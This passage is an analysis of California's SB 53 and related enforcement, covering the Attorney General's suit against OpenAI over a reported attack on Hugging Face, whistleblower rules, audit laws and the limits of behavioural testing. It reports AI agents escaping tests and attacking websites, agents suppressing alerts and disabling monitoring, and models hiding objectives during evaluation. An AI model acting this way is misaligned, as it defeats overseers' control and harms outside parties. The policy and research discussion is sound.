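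A vague claim is weak evidence even if nobody lies. If 98 of the 100 compliant developers and 96 of the others would say that they "take safety seriously", hearing a developer say so should raise a reader's confidence that it is compliant from 50% to just over 50%. Stelling and colleagues found that it is difficult to determine whether a company has kept vague commitments. It is therefore equally difficult to prove that the company lied about keeping them.

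Companies still publish detailed claims, including unflattering ones, which is some evidence against the strongest version of this objection. Five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI reported how many hours testers had spent attacking one of its safeguards and how many attacks had worked. xAI, by contrast, dropped its numerical limit on dishonesty in the first half of 2026. But fear of penalties is only one possible reason, and frameworks were often vague before the law took effect.

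Precise claims have commercial value, which may be why companies continue to make them. A bank deciding whether to trust a model with its computer systems will want more than a promise of appropriate testing. The good-faith exception also gives some protection to a developer whose careful published estimate turns out to be wrong. Because the ban covers misleading statements, a developer can't always avoid it by being vague. For example, a developer that tested a model for only ten minutes would mislead most readers by calling the testing "appropriate".

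The ban also gives investigators a record to test. Without a published claim, an official who obtains a developer's monitoring logs has to work out how much monitoring would have been adequate, and experts could argue about that at length. If the developer had said that it monitored every training run, the official could check that claim against the logs. Even if the claim was poor evidence of monitoring when the company published it, it could become the most important statement in a later case.

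This benefit is greatest where the act makes a developer address a specific subject. A large developer must describe the results of its catastrophic risk assessments, and because omitting them is itself a violation, it can't legally leave out an awkward result. SB 53 doesn't require the dates on which outside evaluators gained and lost access to a model, so a developer that allowed them only two days can omit the dates and still comply. If the act did require them, the developer would have to disclose the two-day limit or risk a penalty for lying or omitting the dates.

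## What investigations and lawsuits have shown beyond the filings

SB 53 doesn't require a developer to hand over the logs, emails and budgets that could prove or disprove its filings. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, can subpoena such records, and if he sues, he can question under oath the people who wrote them. His case against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack is the best test so far of how much those powers add to the filings.

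### From investigation to complaint

In 2025, California Attorney General Rob Bonta was one of the officials who cleared OpenAI's restructuring. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report, he signed a binding agreement that required OpenAI to have an internal committee review each model's safety and security. By early September 2026, he had opened an investigation into the Hugging Face hack. He said he was also watching whether the wider industry complied with state laws on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights, but he didn't list SB 53.

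The subpoena followed on 30 September, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). Alabama had issued its own subpoena in August under its deceptive trade practices law, according to *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). Fifteen state attorneys general also wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, demanding that the company preserve every record of the breach, according to *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent* (The Next Web).

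Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it oversees, in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November, 47 days after serving the subpoena. He accuses them of violating the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and creating a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reported that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them.

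OpenAI rejects the accusation. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) includes a fuller version of the statement, taken from CNBC. In it, OpenAI said it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

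### Whether the state relies on SB 53

The caption of the California Attorney General's complaint cites only the Unfair Competition Law and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public officials act against a public nuisance. The complaint's opening paragraphs don't mention SB 53 either, and neither does the press coverage in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Boone, Smalley and Johnson, 2026).

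The state could still be using SB 53 indirectly. California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) bans "unlawful" business practices, which include violations of other laws. Attorney General Bonta could argue that OpenAI broke SB 53 by ignoring its own framework or misleading the public about catastrophic risk, and seek a remedy under the UCL. It is unconfirmed whether he makes that argument in the detailed claims.

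He doesn't appear to be seeking SB 53's penalties. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted report, states that he is requesting $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, which is the UCL figure. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, less than SB 53's maximum for a single violation.

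No explanation from Bonta for this choice has surfaced, but several plausible reasons exist:

- SB 53 expressly provides only a civil penalty for a false statement or a broken framework. Under the UCL, a judge can also order a company to change its conduct, which seems to be Bonta's main aim.
- Cal OES had already decided that the attack wasn't reportable, so a claim that OpenAI should have reported it under SB 53 would have put Bonta at odds with another state agency.
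- An SB 53 claim could begin with a long argument about which of OpenAI's two frameworks bound the company. Under the UCL, either one could mislead a customer.
- The UCL covers misleading claims about any subject, and a plaintiff doesn't have to prove intent. SB 53's ban is narrower and has a good-faith exception.

The California Attorney General's lawyers also know the UCL well and have used it against Hyundai and Kia, for example. SB 53, however, is less than a year old, and courts have had little chance to interpret it.

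### Where the allegations come from

Everything in the complaint is an allegation that the state makes "based on information and belief", meaning it believes the facts are true but isn't vouching for them from first-hand knowledge. The allegations also draw on very different sources.

| Source | What the state takes from it | Public before the suit? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 filings | Nothing that the opening paragraphs identify as coming from one | Not applicable |
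| OpenAI's other public statements | Assurances about monitoring and secure test environments; later disclosures of problems with both | Yes |
| Investigations of the attack | How many agents used the message board and joined the attack | Yes; the figures match those of METR and Redwood Research |
| OpenAI's answers to the Attorney General | More than 80 losses of control during testing; redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders | The count appears to be new |
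| Current and former employees | A warning about catastrophic loss of control | Apparently |

California's Attorney General alleges that OpenAI told the public it conducted its experimental tests "under strict control and with constant oversight". That resembles a statement about continuous monitoring in OpenAI's SB 53 framework. The framework's statement appears in a section on security, however, so OpenAI could argue that it refers to intruders rather than to the company's own models. If the state relies on that statement, the filing would be evidence of what OpenAI promised, but the state would need other records to show what the company did.

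Some of the most damaging material comes from OpenAI's voluntary disclosures. Boone reports that the complaint cites the company's announcement in early October that agents deployed inside OpenAI had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. It also cites OpenAI research published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Other developers may notice that the state used OpenAI's voluntary disclosures in its lawsuit.

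Current and former employees warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Their statement is about this danger rather than resources, and the state doesn't quote any of them, at least in the opening paragraphs, saying that OpenAI refused a request for staff or shortened a test.

### More than 80 losses of control

The count of more than 80 losses of control is the clearest example of something the state learned by asking. SB 53 defines reportable incidents so narrowly that OpenAI could have had all of these incidents without having to report any of them to Cal OES.

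The number is hard to interpret because OpenAI hasn't publicly explained what it counted. An incident could be one agent opening a website its instructions prohibited, or it could be the attack on Hugging Face, which involved hundreds of agents. The company also hasn't given the period covered or the number of tests it ran. Eighty incidents in 1,000 tests would suggest a serious weakness, but eighty in ten million might not. The total may also have risen because OpenAI rechecked old records with better monitors.

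Bonta says OpenAI wouldn't fill these gaps. He alleges that the company "thwarted" his investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and that it answered his subpoenas mostly with public information and blog posts. According to Headwaters Wire, he alleges that OpenAI "failed to substantially comply" with the September subpoena. OpenAI says it engaged constructively, which contradicts this in general terms, but the quoted parts of its statement don't address the subpoenas.

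Forty-seven days isn't long for a large company to collect and review internal records. OpenAI may have had legitimate objections to the scope of the request, or it may have been stalling. The subpoena's full demands and the correspondence about them would help show which is true.

### Growth ahead of safety

Bonta has stated the alleged trade-off more bluntly than any developer does in its filings. He wrote in his newsletter that "OpenAI put growth and speed ahead of safety," according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). In the complaint, he calls the attack the predictable result of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability".

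He makes at least an allegation for each part of the four-part test. He alleges that OpenAI gave its tests too little monitoring and protection by the standard of its own policies. According to Headwaters Wire, he says one of those policies, the Preparedness Framework, called for continuous monitoring. He identifies growth as the competing aim and the company's culture as the link between that aim and the shortfall.

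The link is the weakest part of the state's case. The state supports it mainly by alleging that OpenAI missed or ignored warnings, broke its own rules and kept testing despite having reason to think its protections were inadequate. A company might do all this because it was in a hurry or because its teams failed to share warnings, as OpenAI's account of its July outage suggests. If the state had found a manager's message refusing to pay for monitoring, it would probably have quoted it in the opening pages. The absence of such a message there is some evidence that the state didn't have one by November, which is unsurprising if OpenAI had handed over as little as Bonta alleges.

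OpenAI's argument that every major lab faces the same problem has some support. Johnson notes that METR has testified to Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. But an industry-wide problem doesn't explain why OpenAI left its existing reasoning monitors off during these tests.

In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the press release announcing the suit, California Attorney General Bonta's office also objects to the public bearing the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". This is a reasonable way to think about a trade-off, because a developer that saves money on a secure test environment may leave another company to pay for the clean-up. To measure how much cost was shifted, the state would need to know what OpenAI saved and what its victims spent,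 but it has given neither figure in the parts of its case that the press has described.

The available allegations contain no safety budget, headcount or planned launch date. The closest thing to a resource figure is the length of a training pause. According to Headwaters Wire, OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models on 25 September and ended it six days later, on 1 October. A pause delays research, so this was a trade-off in favor of safety, but its length doesn't show whether OpenAI had finished the work it stopped to do.

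Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm to ChatGPT users. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that the company put speed to market and commercial gain ahead of users' safety, despite warnings from experts inside and outside the company. The case may also contain a more direct figure, as the news site Tokenfeed reports that the state alleges OpenAI gave 1% to 2% of its computing power to safety instead of a promised 20%. Like California, Florida makes its claims on information and belief, except those about public statements.

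Even if the percentages are right, they may not measure the same thing. In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a team researching how to control superhuman AI. If its capacity later grew tenfold, that amount would be 2% of the new total, and OpenAI could have kept its promise while reporting a share in the range that Florida criticises. A court would need the number of computing hours, the period they cover and a definition of safety work.

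### What discovery could add

If the case goes ahead, each side will be able to demand documents and testimony from the other during discovery. The state could then look for evidence that Bonta has apparently not obtained through his subpoenas.

| What the state could request | What it might establish |
|---|---|
| Budget proposals for monitoring and secure test environments, with the amounts approved | Whether OpenAI turned down protections that its own staff had proposed |
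| Staffing requests, and the on-call rota for 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert | Whether a shortage of people affected the decision to let the evaluation continue |
| Internal launch schedules from May to July | Whether the team was working to a deadline |
| Messages about leaving the reasoning monitors off | Whether the reason was cost, speed, confidence in the test environment or an oversight |
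| Assessments of the research model made before the attack | Whether OpenAI really underestimated its abilities, as its chief scientist said |

These records could either prove the growth allegation or clear OpenAI of it. If, for example, an engineer had proposed turning on the monitors in May and a manager had replied that the computing power was needed for a launch, the records would connect the missing safeguard to a competing aim. If the manager had instead replied that the model was too weak to escape, they would support OpenAI's explanation, though the company might still have been careless.

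Bonta can win without proving motive, because under the UCL a statement can be fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, whatever the speaker's reasons. But for "unfair" practices, California courts sometimes use a test in which they weigh the harm against the company's reasons, justifications and motives. If OpenAI argued in its defense that more monitoring would have cost too much or delayed important research, its budgets and schedules would become relevant.

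The public might see little of this. OpenAI can withhold its lawyers' confidential advice and ask the judge to protect trade secrets, and documents that the parties exchange but never file in court usually stay private. Staff may also have made important decisions in conversations that nobody recorded. A settlement could end the case before trial, although it could also require disclosure. When Minnesota settled with the tobacco industry in 1998, after nearly four years of litigation, the terms helped make millions of pages of internal documents public.

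### The advocacy groups' suit

Four days before Bonta sued, four advocacy groups (Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the UCL. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, the groups seek a court order rather than money. Their lead lawyer, Matthew Platkin, is a former New Jersey attorney general.

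The groups base much of their case on public statements by the companies and their leaders. They cite Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes very badly, and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". They also quote Anthropic's amended share prospectus of 10 November, in which the company warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

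That warning shows that Anthropic takes the possibility seriously enough to tell investors. It is weaker evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, because companies tend to describe remote dangers in a prospectus to avoid later claims that they hid them.

The two cases also differ on safeguards. Bonta alleges that OpenAI left out protections it could have used, so evidence about money, staff and time would help him. OpenAI's later test of its monitors on records of the attack somewhat supports his theory. The advocacy groups argue that the developers have "no realistic plan" and that nobody has a reliable way to control these systems. If they are right, a company could double its safety budget and still endanger the public. The groups could therefore win without showing that any developer had spent too little, and their opening pages do not compare safety spending across the five companies.

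### Private plaintiffs and SB 53

The groups cite only the UCL in their caption and don't mention SB 53 in their opening paragraphs. Only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's penalties, so their case still raises the question of whether a private plaintiff could enforce SB 53 through the UCL.

California's Supreme Court has let private plaintiffs use the state's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) to sue over violations of other laws that gave them no right to sue. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), it let a private company sue shops over illegal cigarette sales to minors, although the criminal law involved gave private parties no right to sue. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), it allowed a UCL claim based on a federal banking law after Congress had removed that law's private right of action.

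The Legislature can block such claims, as it did in the California Consumer Privacy Act, which bars people from using a violation as the basis for a private suit under another law. SB 53's penalty section contains no similar bar, and a private plaintiff under the UCL would seek an injunction or restitution, not the civil penalty. Developers could reply that lawmakers chose a single enforcer to spare companies scattered lawsuits over technical documents. The wording seems to favor the plaintiffs, but no appellate court appears to have ruled on this.

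The UCL's financial-loss requirement is another obstacle. A bank that bought access to a model because of a false claim about its testing might meet it. For advocacy groups, the most helpful precedent is *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), in which the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can sue if it diverted staff time to counter a practice that threatened its existing mission. Time spent preparing the lawsuit doesn't count. A group relying on SB 53 would have to trace its costs to a specific breach, such as a misleading system card, not just to the general danger of AI.

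If a lawsuit succeeded, a judge could order the developer to follow its framework or correct a false statement, but SB 53 would give the judge no basis for ordering it to publish a safety budget. Discovery would be more useful to an outsider trying to identify a trade-off, because it could reach budgets and internal messages even in a case about a single misleading sentence.

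## Employee reports and outside audits

An employee or an outside auditor could uncover the facts about money, staff and time that the filings leave out. Subpoenas and lawsuits usually come after something has gone wrong, whereas an employee can report a shortened test before the model is released, and an auditor can check a developer's records even in a year without an incident. SB 53 protects some employees who come forward, but California doesn't yet require any developer to hire an auditor.

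### Who may report, and to whom

Staff at AI companies were asking for legal protection well before SB 53. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher who in 2024 put nearly $2 million in equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn". LawAI, a legal research institute, quotes the letter's objection that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

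SB 53 partly answers that objection. In the text that AGORA reproduces, a covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for a protected disclosure, or use a policy or contract to prevent one. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows one of two things:

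1. the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk;
2. the developer has violated SB 53, for example by breaking its framework or making a false statement.

The employee may report a problem to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct it. Journalists, outside evaluators and Cal OES aren't on the list. Luskin (2025) writes in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that it is unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority.

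The public will learn little from these reports directly, because the California Public Records Act doesn't apply to them. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must send the Legislature and the Governor an anonymised, aggregated yearly summary. A reader might learn that employees had complained about testing, but not which company they worked for.

### The anonymous internal channel

A large frontier developer must also give covered employees a way to raise the same two concerns anonymously inside the company. It must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any the employee has accused of wrongdoing.

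The quarterly report could matter in a later court case. If directors read in March that a team had skipped a test, and the company published a claim in April that it had run every test, the company would have trouble using SB 53's exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith.

Anonymity is harder to guarantee in practice. If only five people knew about the skipped test, their manager could probably guess who reported it. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* also describes a gap between the two standards of belief. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but reasonable cause to claim protection from retaliation. Someone who sincerely reports a weak suspicion could therefore use the channel correctly and still have no claim under this part of the act if the company identifies and fires them.

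### A test cut from four weeks to one

Suppose an engineer at a large frontier developer tests models for biological weapons risk. Her team had four weeks to test the previous model, but her manager writes that they have one week for the new one because a rival is about to launch. If she tells the Attorney General, whether SB 53 protects her depends mostly on what her employer has published.

| What the developer has published | What else the engineer knows | Does SB 53 protect her report? |
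|---|---|---|
| A framework that promises at least four weeks of testing | Nothing more | Yes, because the developer broke its framework |
| A framework with no minimum period, and a system card claiming four weeks of testing | Nothing more | Yes, because the claim appears to be materially false |
| A framework with no minimum period, and a system card that doesn't give the length of testing | Nothing more | Probably not |
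| The same framework and system card as in the row above | Early results suggested that the model could guide a novice in making a pathogen, and the cancelled weeks would have settled the question | Probably, because she could reasonably see a specific and substantial danger |

The third row is the most troubling. The engineer has everything an outsider would need to show a safety resource trade-off, but a shorter test isn't in itself a violation or a specific danger, so SB 53 probably wouldn't stop the company from firing her for reporting it. A developer that writes a vague framework therefore reduces both what its employees can safely report and what outsiders can check.

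In the first two rows, SB 53 would protect the engineer even if she were wrong, as long as her belief was reasonable. For example, another team might have completed the other three weeks of testing without her knowledge. In every row, protection also depends on whom she tells. If she took the manager's message to a newspaper, SB 53 wouldn't protect her even if the company had broken an explicit promise.

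### Is the definition of "covered employee" too narrow?

Luskin calls the definition "quite narrow". It leaves out contractors, consultants, external auditors and employees whose work doesn't directly address the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI finds it ambiguous. A court could limit it to the few people who work on catastrophic risk, or extend it to anyone with a role in information security, because the act's employment provisions count some thefts of model weights as critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but an engineer deciding whether to speak up can't be certain a court would agree.

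The final act doesn't protect contractors, even though developers often hire them for red-teaming and safety evaluations and they may know exactly how long a test lasted. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, an investigation for the San Francisco Public Press, that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible for protection. He found that under the new requirements, companies could have legally disciplined, sued or fired many well-known insiders who had spoken out about unsafe practices. Several early supporters of the bill expressed regret, including the Signals Network, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers.

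The best reply to these critics is that SB 53 adds to California's general whistleblower law and expressly preserves the rights it grants. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to a government agency or to someone in the company with authority over the matter. A technician who schedules computing jobs could therefore report that the developer had broken a four-week promise, even if the technician is not a covered employee under SB 53. LawAI considers this one of the act's main achievements, because employees can now report a company's false claims about its framework, though only to government authorities. Luskin also acknowledges that California courts allow a wrongful-discharge claim when a firing violates public policy, and that AI employees have "significant rights" under that rule.

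This reply works for the first two rows of the table but not for the last. Section 1102.5 covers only violations, so an employee who sees a danger that breaks no law must rely on SB 53, which protects only covered employees. The danger must also be very large. LawAI points out that a foreseeable risk of 49 deaths wouldn't qualify, whereas New York's existing whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person.

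Luskin and LawAI disagree about how much an employee has to know. Luskin reads the definition of catastrophic risk as requiring more than a good-faith belief, and expects companies to litigate every qualification in it. LawAI considers "reasonable cause to believe" friendly to whistleblowers, but worries that the difficulty of estimating catastrophic harm will discourage them anyway. LawAI's reading fits the text better, because the employee doesn't have to prove that the risk exists. Employees may still hesitate to report, since they could lose their jobs before a court decides whether their belief was reasonable.

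### Proving retaliation

If a developer fires an engineer after she makes a protected report, she must first show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. She can ask the court for a temporary order while the case continues, and the judge must consider whether refusing it would deter her colleagues from speaking. If she wins, the court can also make the developer pay her lawyers' fees.

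Even so, a company rarely gives retaliation as its reason for firing someone. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those objections and gave a different reason, which she denies. They write that almost nobody could prove such a firing was retaliation. Child safety is also mostly outside SB 53, whose protections concern catastrophic risk and violations of the act.

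The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, a hundredth of SB 53's maximum for a false statement. LawAI calls it "meagre" and expects employee lawsuits to be a stronger deterrent, since they could lead to damages. Luskin objects that the act doesn't spell out back pay or compensatory and punitive damages.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave few other details.

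The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve the ability to monitor AI. The three said in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

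Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a confidentiality policy while trying to make AI safer, and OpenAI may have enforced that policy more strictly because it disliked the result. The wording of the policy, the messages to METR and OpenAI's treatment of similar breaches would help show which explanation is better.

Nothing reported so far establishes that SB 53 protected the three people OpenAI dismissed. They may well have been covered employees, but the act doesn't list METR as a recipient of protected reports, and the press accounts don't describe a report to the Attorney General or an allegation to a manager that OpenAI had broken the act. If one of them did make such a report and it contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would have to meet the "clear and convincing" standard.

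The dismissals also don't show a safety resource trade-off. The researchers accuse OpenAI of putting corporate interests first when it fired them, but in the reported parts of their account they don't say that it cut a budget, a team or a test. The effect on other employees may matter more. The three fear that OpenAI's messages about the firings have discouraged open disagreement about safety. If staff become reluctant to talk to evaluators, future investigations like METR's, which is one of the main sources of outside information about the July attack, could be less informative.

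Nolan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that the public currently hears only as much about a lab's safety incidents as the lab chooses to disclose. The Attorney General's later lawsuit is a partial exception because it includes a count of losses of control, though that count came from OpenAI.

### California's two audit laws

An auditor with a contract and a right to see records depends less on one employee's courage than a system of employee reports does. On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two laws to regulate auditors' work, SB 813 and AB 1405. Neither law requires a developer to undergo an audit, so the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* (2026) is misleading.

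| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| What it creates | A state designation for expert auditors, called independent verification organisations | A public registry of AI auditors |
| Deadline for the state | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |
| Must a developer hire an auditor? | No | No |
| Must an auditor take part? | No | Yes, to audit compliance with state law from 2029 |
| What the auditor reports | Its methods, funding and governance, to the state each year | Its findings, to the company it audited |

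Earlier drafts of SB 813 would have given developers a stronger incentive to hire an auditor. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early version would have let approved private bodies certify AI models. If a certified model hurt someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. A later draft dropped certification and proposed a state commission instead. According to a California Assembly analysis, the commission would have set minimum compliance standards and more demanding safety standards.

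Lawmakers also dropped the commission. Under the final law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows an identified standard is relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm but doesn't decide the case. A developer might still want an audit to reassure a customer or a jury, but a developer that expects an embarrassing result has little reason to request one.

The companies being audited will also pay for these audits. SB 813 requires the state to consider whether an organisation avoids fees that depend on its findings. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) contains further rules on independence, including bans on auditors reviewing their own work and on their staff seeking a job with the company during the audit. These rules should prevent the worst conflicts of interest, but an auditor hoping for next year's contract could still be lenient.

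### Would an auditor see staffing and schedules?

Neither law gives an auditor the power to demand staff lists, budgets or launch plans. The auditor's access depends on its contract with the developer and on the question it has agreed to answer.

An auditor checking whether the engineer's employer had kept a promise of four weeks of testing would need the test dates, and would quickly find that the team had only one week. If the framework made no promise about testing time or staffing, the auditor might never ask about either.

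AB 1405 makes it harder for a developer to hide a refusal to give its auditor evidence or access. The audit report must describe whether the company followed its internal safety standards within the scope of the audit, and any material gaps in the evidence or access available to the auditor. The auditor would have to record a withheld test calendar, for example, if the gap was material. But the report goes to the developer, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it or send it to the state.

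The auditor must keep the report and its supporting documents for at least ten years. If a developer had deleted its own test records, an investigator with a subpoena might still be able to get copies from the auditor. AB 1405 also protects an auditor's employee who reports the auditor for breaking the new rules, but doesn't mention reports about the developer.

### Auditors under the White House accord

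Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire auditors much sooner, by 31 December 2026. The commitment carries out part of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary promises the companies signed with President Trump in September.

The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, on 31 January 2027, so the companies may choose their auditors before they know the standards. The standards and each company's contract will determine whether those auditors see safety budgets and test schedules. Auditors reviewing financial-style controls might confirm that someone approved a release but not check whether that person had enough time to review the tests.

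### The state's case for mandatory verification

California officials want to go further. The Government Operations Agency, working with Cal OES and four outside experts (Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich), has recommended that the state, not the companies, set baseline safety standards and that independent testing be mandatory. In its press release of 18 November, the Governor's office contrasted these recommendations with the voluntary approach in Washington.

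State standards could solve the problem in the third row of the engineer's table. If the state required four weeks of biological testing, her employer couldn't avoid the requirement by leaving it out of its framework, and she could safely report a one-week test as a violation. An independent verifier working with the company throughout development might also notice the shortened schedule without her help. But the press release doesn't mention testing periods or safety staffing, and the Legislature would still have to turn the recommendations into law.

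In the Carnegie Endowment's study of SB 53, Ziosi and co-authors support more verification in general terms, writing that "a robust verification ecosystem" can help policymakers make better decisions. They expect many governments to want confidence that a model has had appropriate safety tests before its release. They also credit SB 53's approach with empowering government bodies to check industry claims. That is generous, because the act gives Cal OES no power to inspect a developer's records.

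Several contributors to the study have since changed jobs. Cuéllar is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who was on the advisory group, is at OpenAI. Michael Chen has joined Cal OES, and Stephen Clare and Alasdair Phillips-Robins are at Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker. These moves don't discredit the advice, and their new employers' interests differ. Stricter verification would cost Anthropic and OpenAI money, although they could afford it more easily than smaller rivals. It could also give Cal OES more authority.

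### Claims that testing can't verify

Even an auditor with plenty of time couldn't confirm every safety claim. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that tests of a model's behavior can show that it has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks a hidden objective. A model that conceals an objective during a test can leave the same record as a model with no hidden objective. If both kinds would pass equally often, the auditor can't tell from a pass which kind was tested.

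Seth and Sankarapu compare the access that independent evaluators would seem to need under seven sets of rules with the access they usually get. Only SB 53 receives their worst rating, which means that checking the relevant claims would take access that evaluators don't currently have at scale. The rating seems harsh on one point, because SB 53 requires developers to describe their assessments, not to prove that a model has no hidden aims. They accept that a company could still comply with the law, but they are measuring whether an outsider could verify the underlying claim. They base the comparison on voluntary access agreements from 2024 and 2025 and exclude special arrangements.

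Their argument affects how much the engineer's missing three weeks matter. More time could help her team discover whether a model can assist with a biological weapon, because they can try to elicit that ability. Three more weeks of the same kind of testing might do little to reveal a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. A developer could therefore decide in good faith to spend the time on a better method, and an auditor who looked only at how long testing lasted would mistake that decision for a cut.

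Better methods may need access to the model's internal workings. Seth and Sankarapu cite research in which linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Building the probes required both that activity and suitable examples, and independent evaluators rarely get either. Seth and Sankarapu don't think interpretability, the study of these internal workings, is mature enough to close the gap alone. They recommend adding such methods to developers' voluntary agreements with evaluators before any government requires them.
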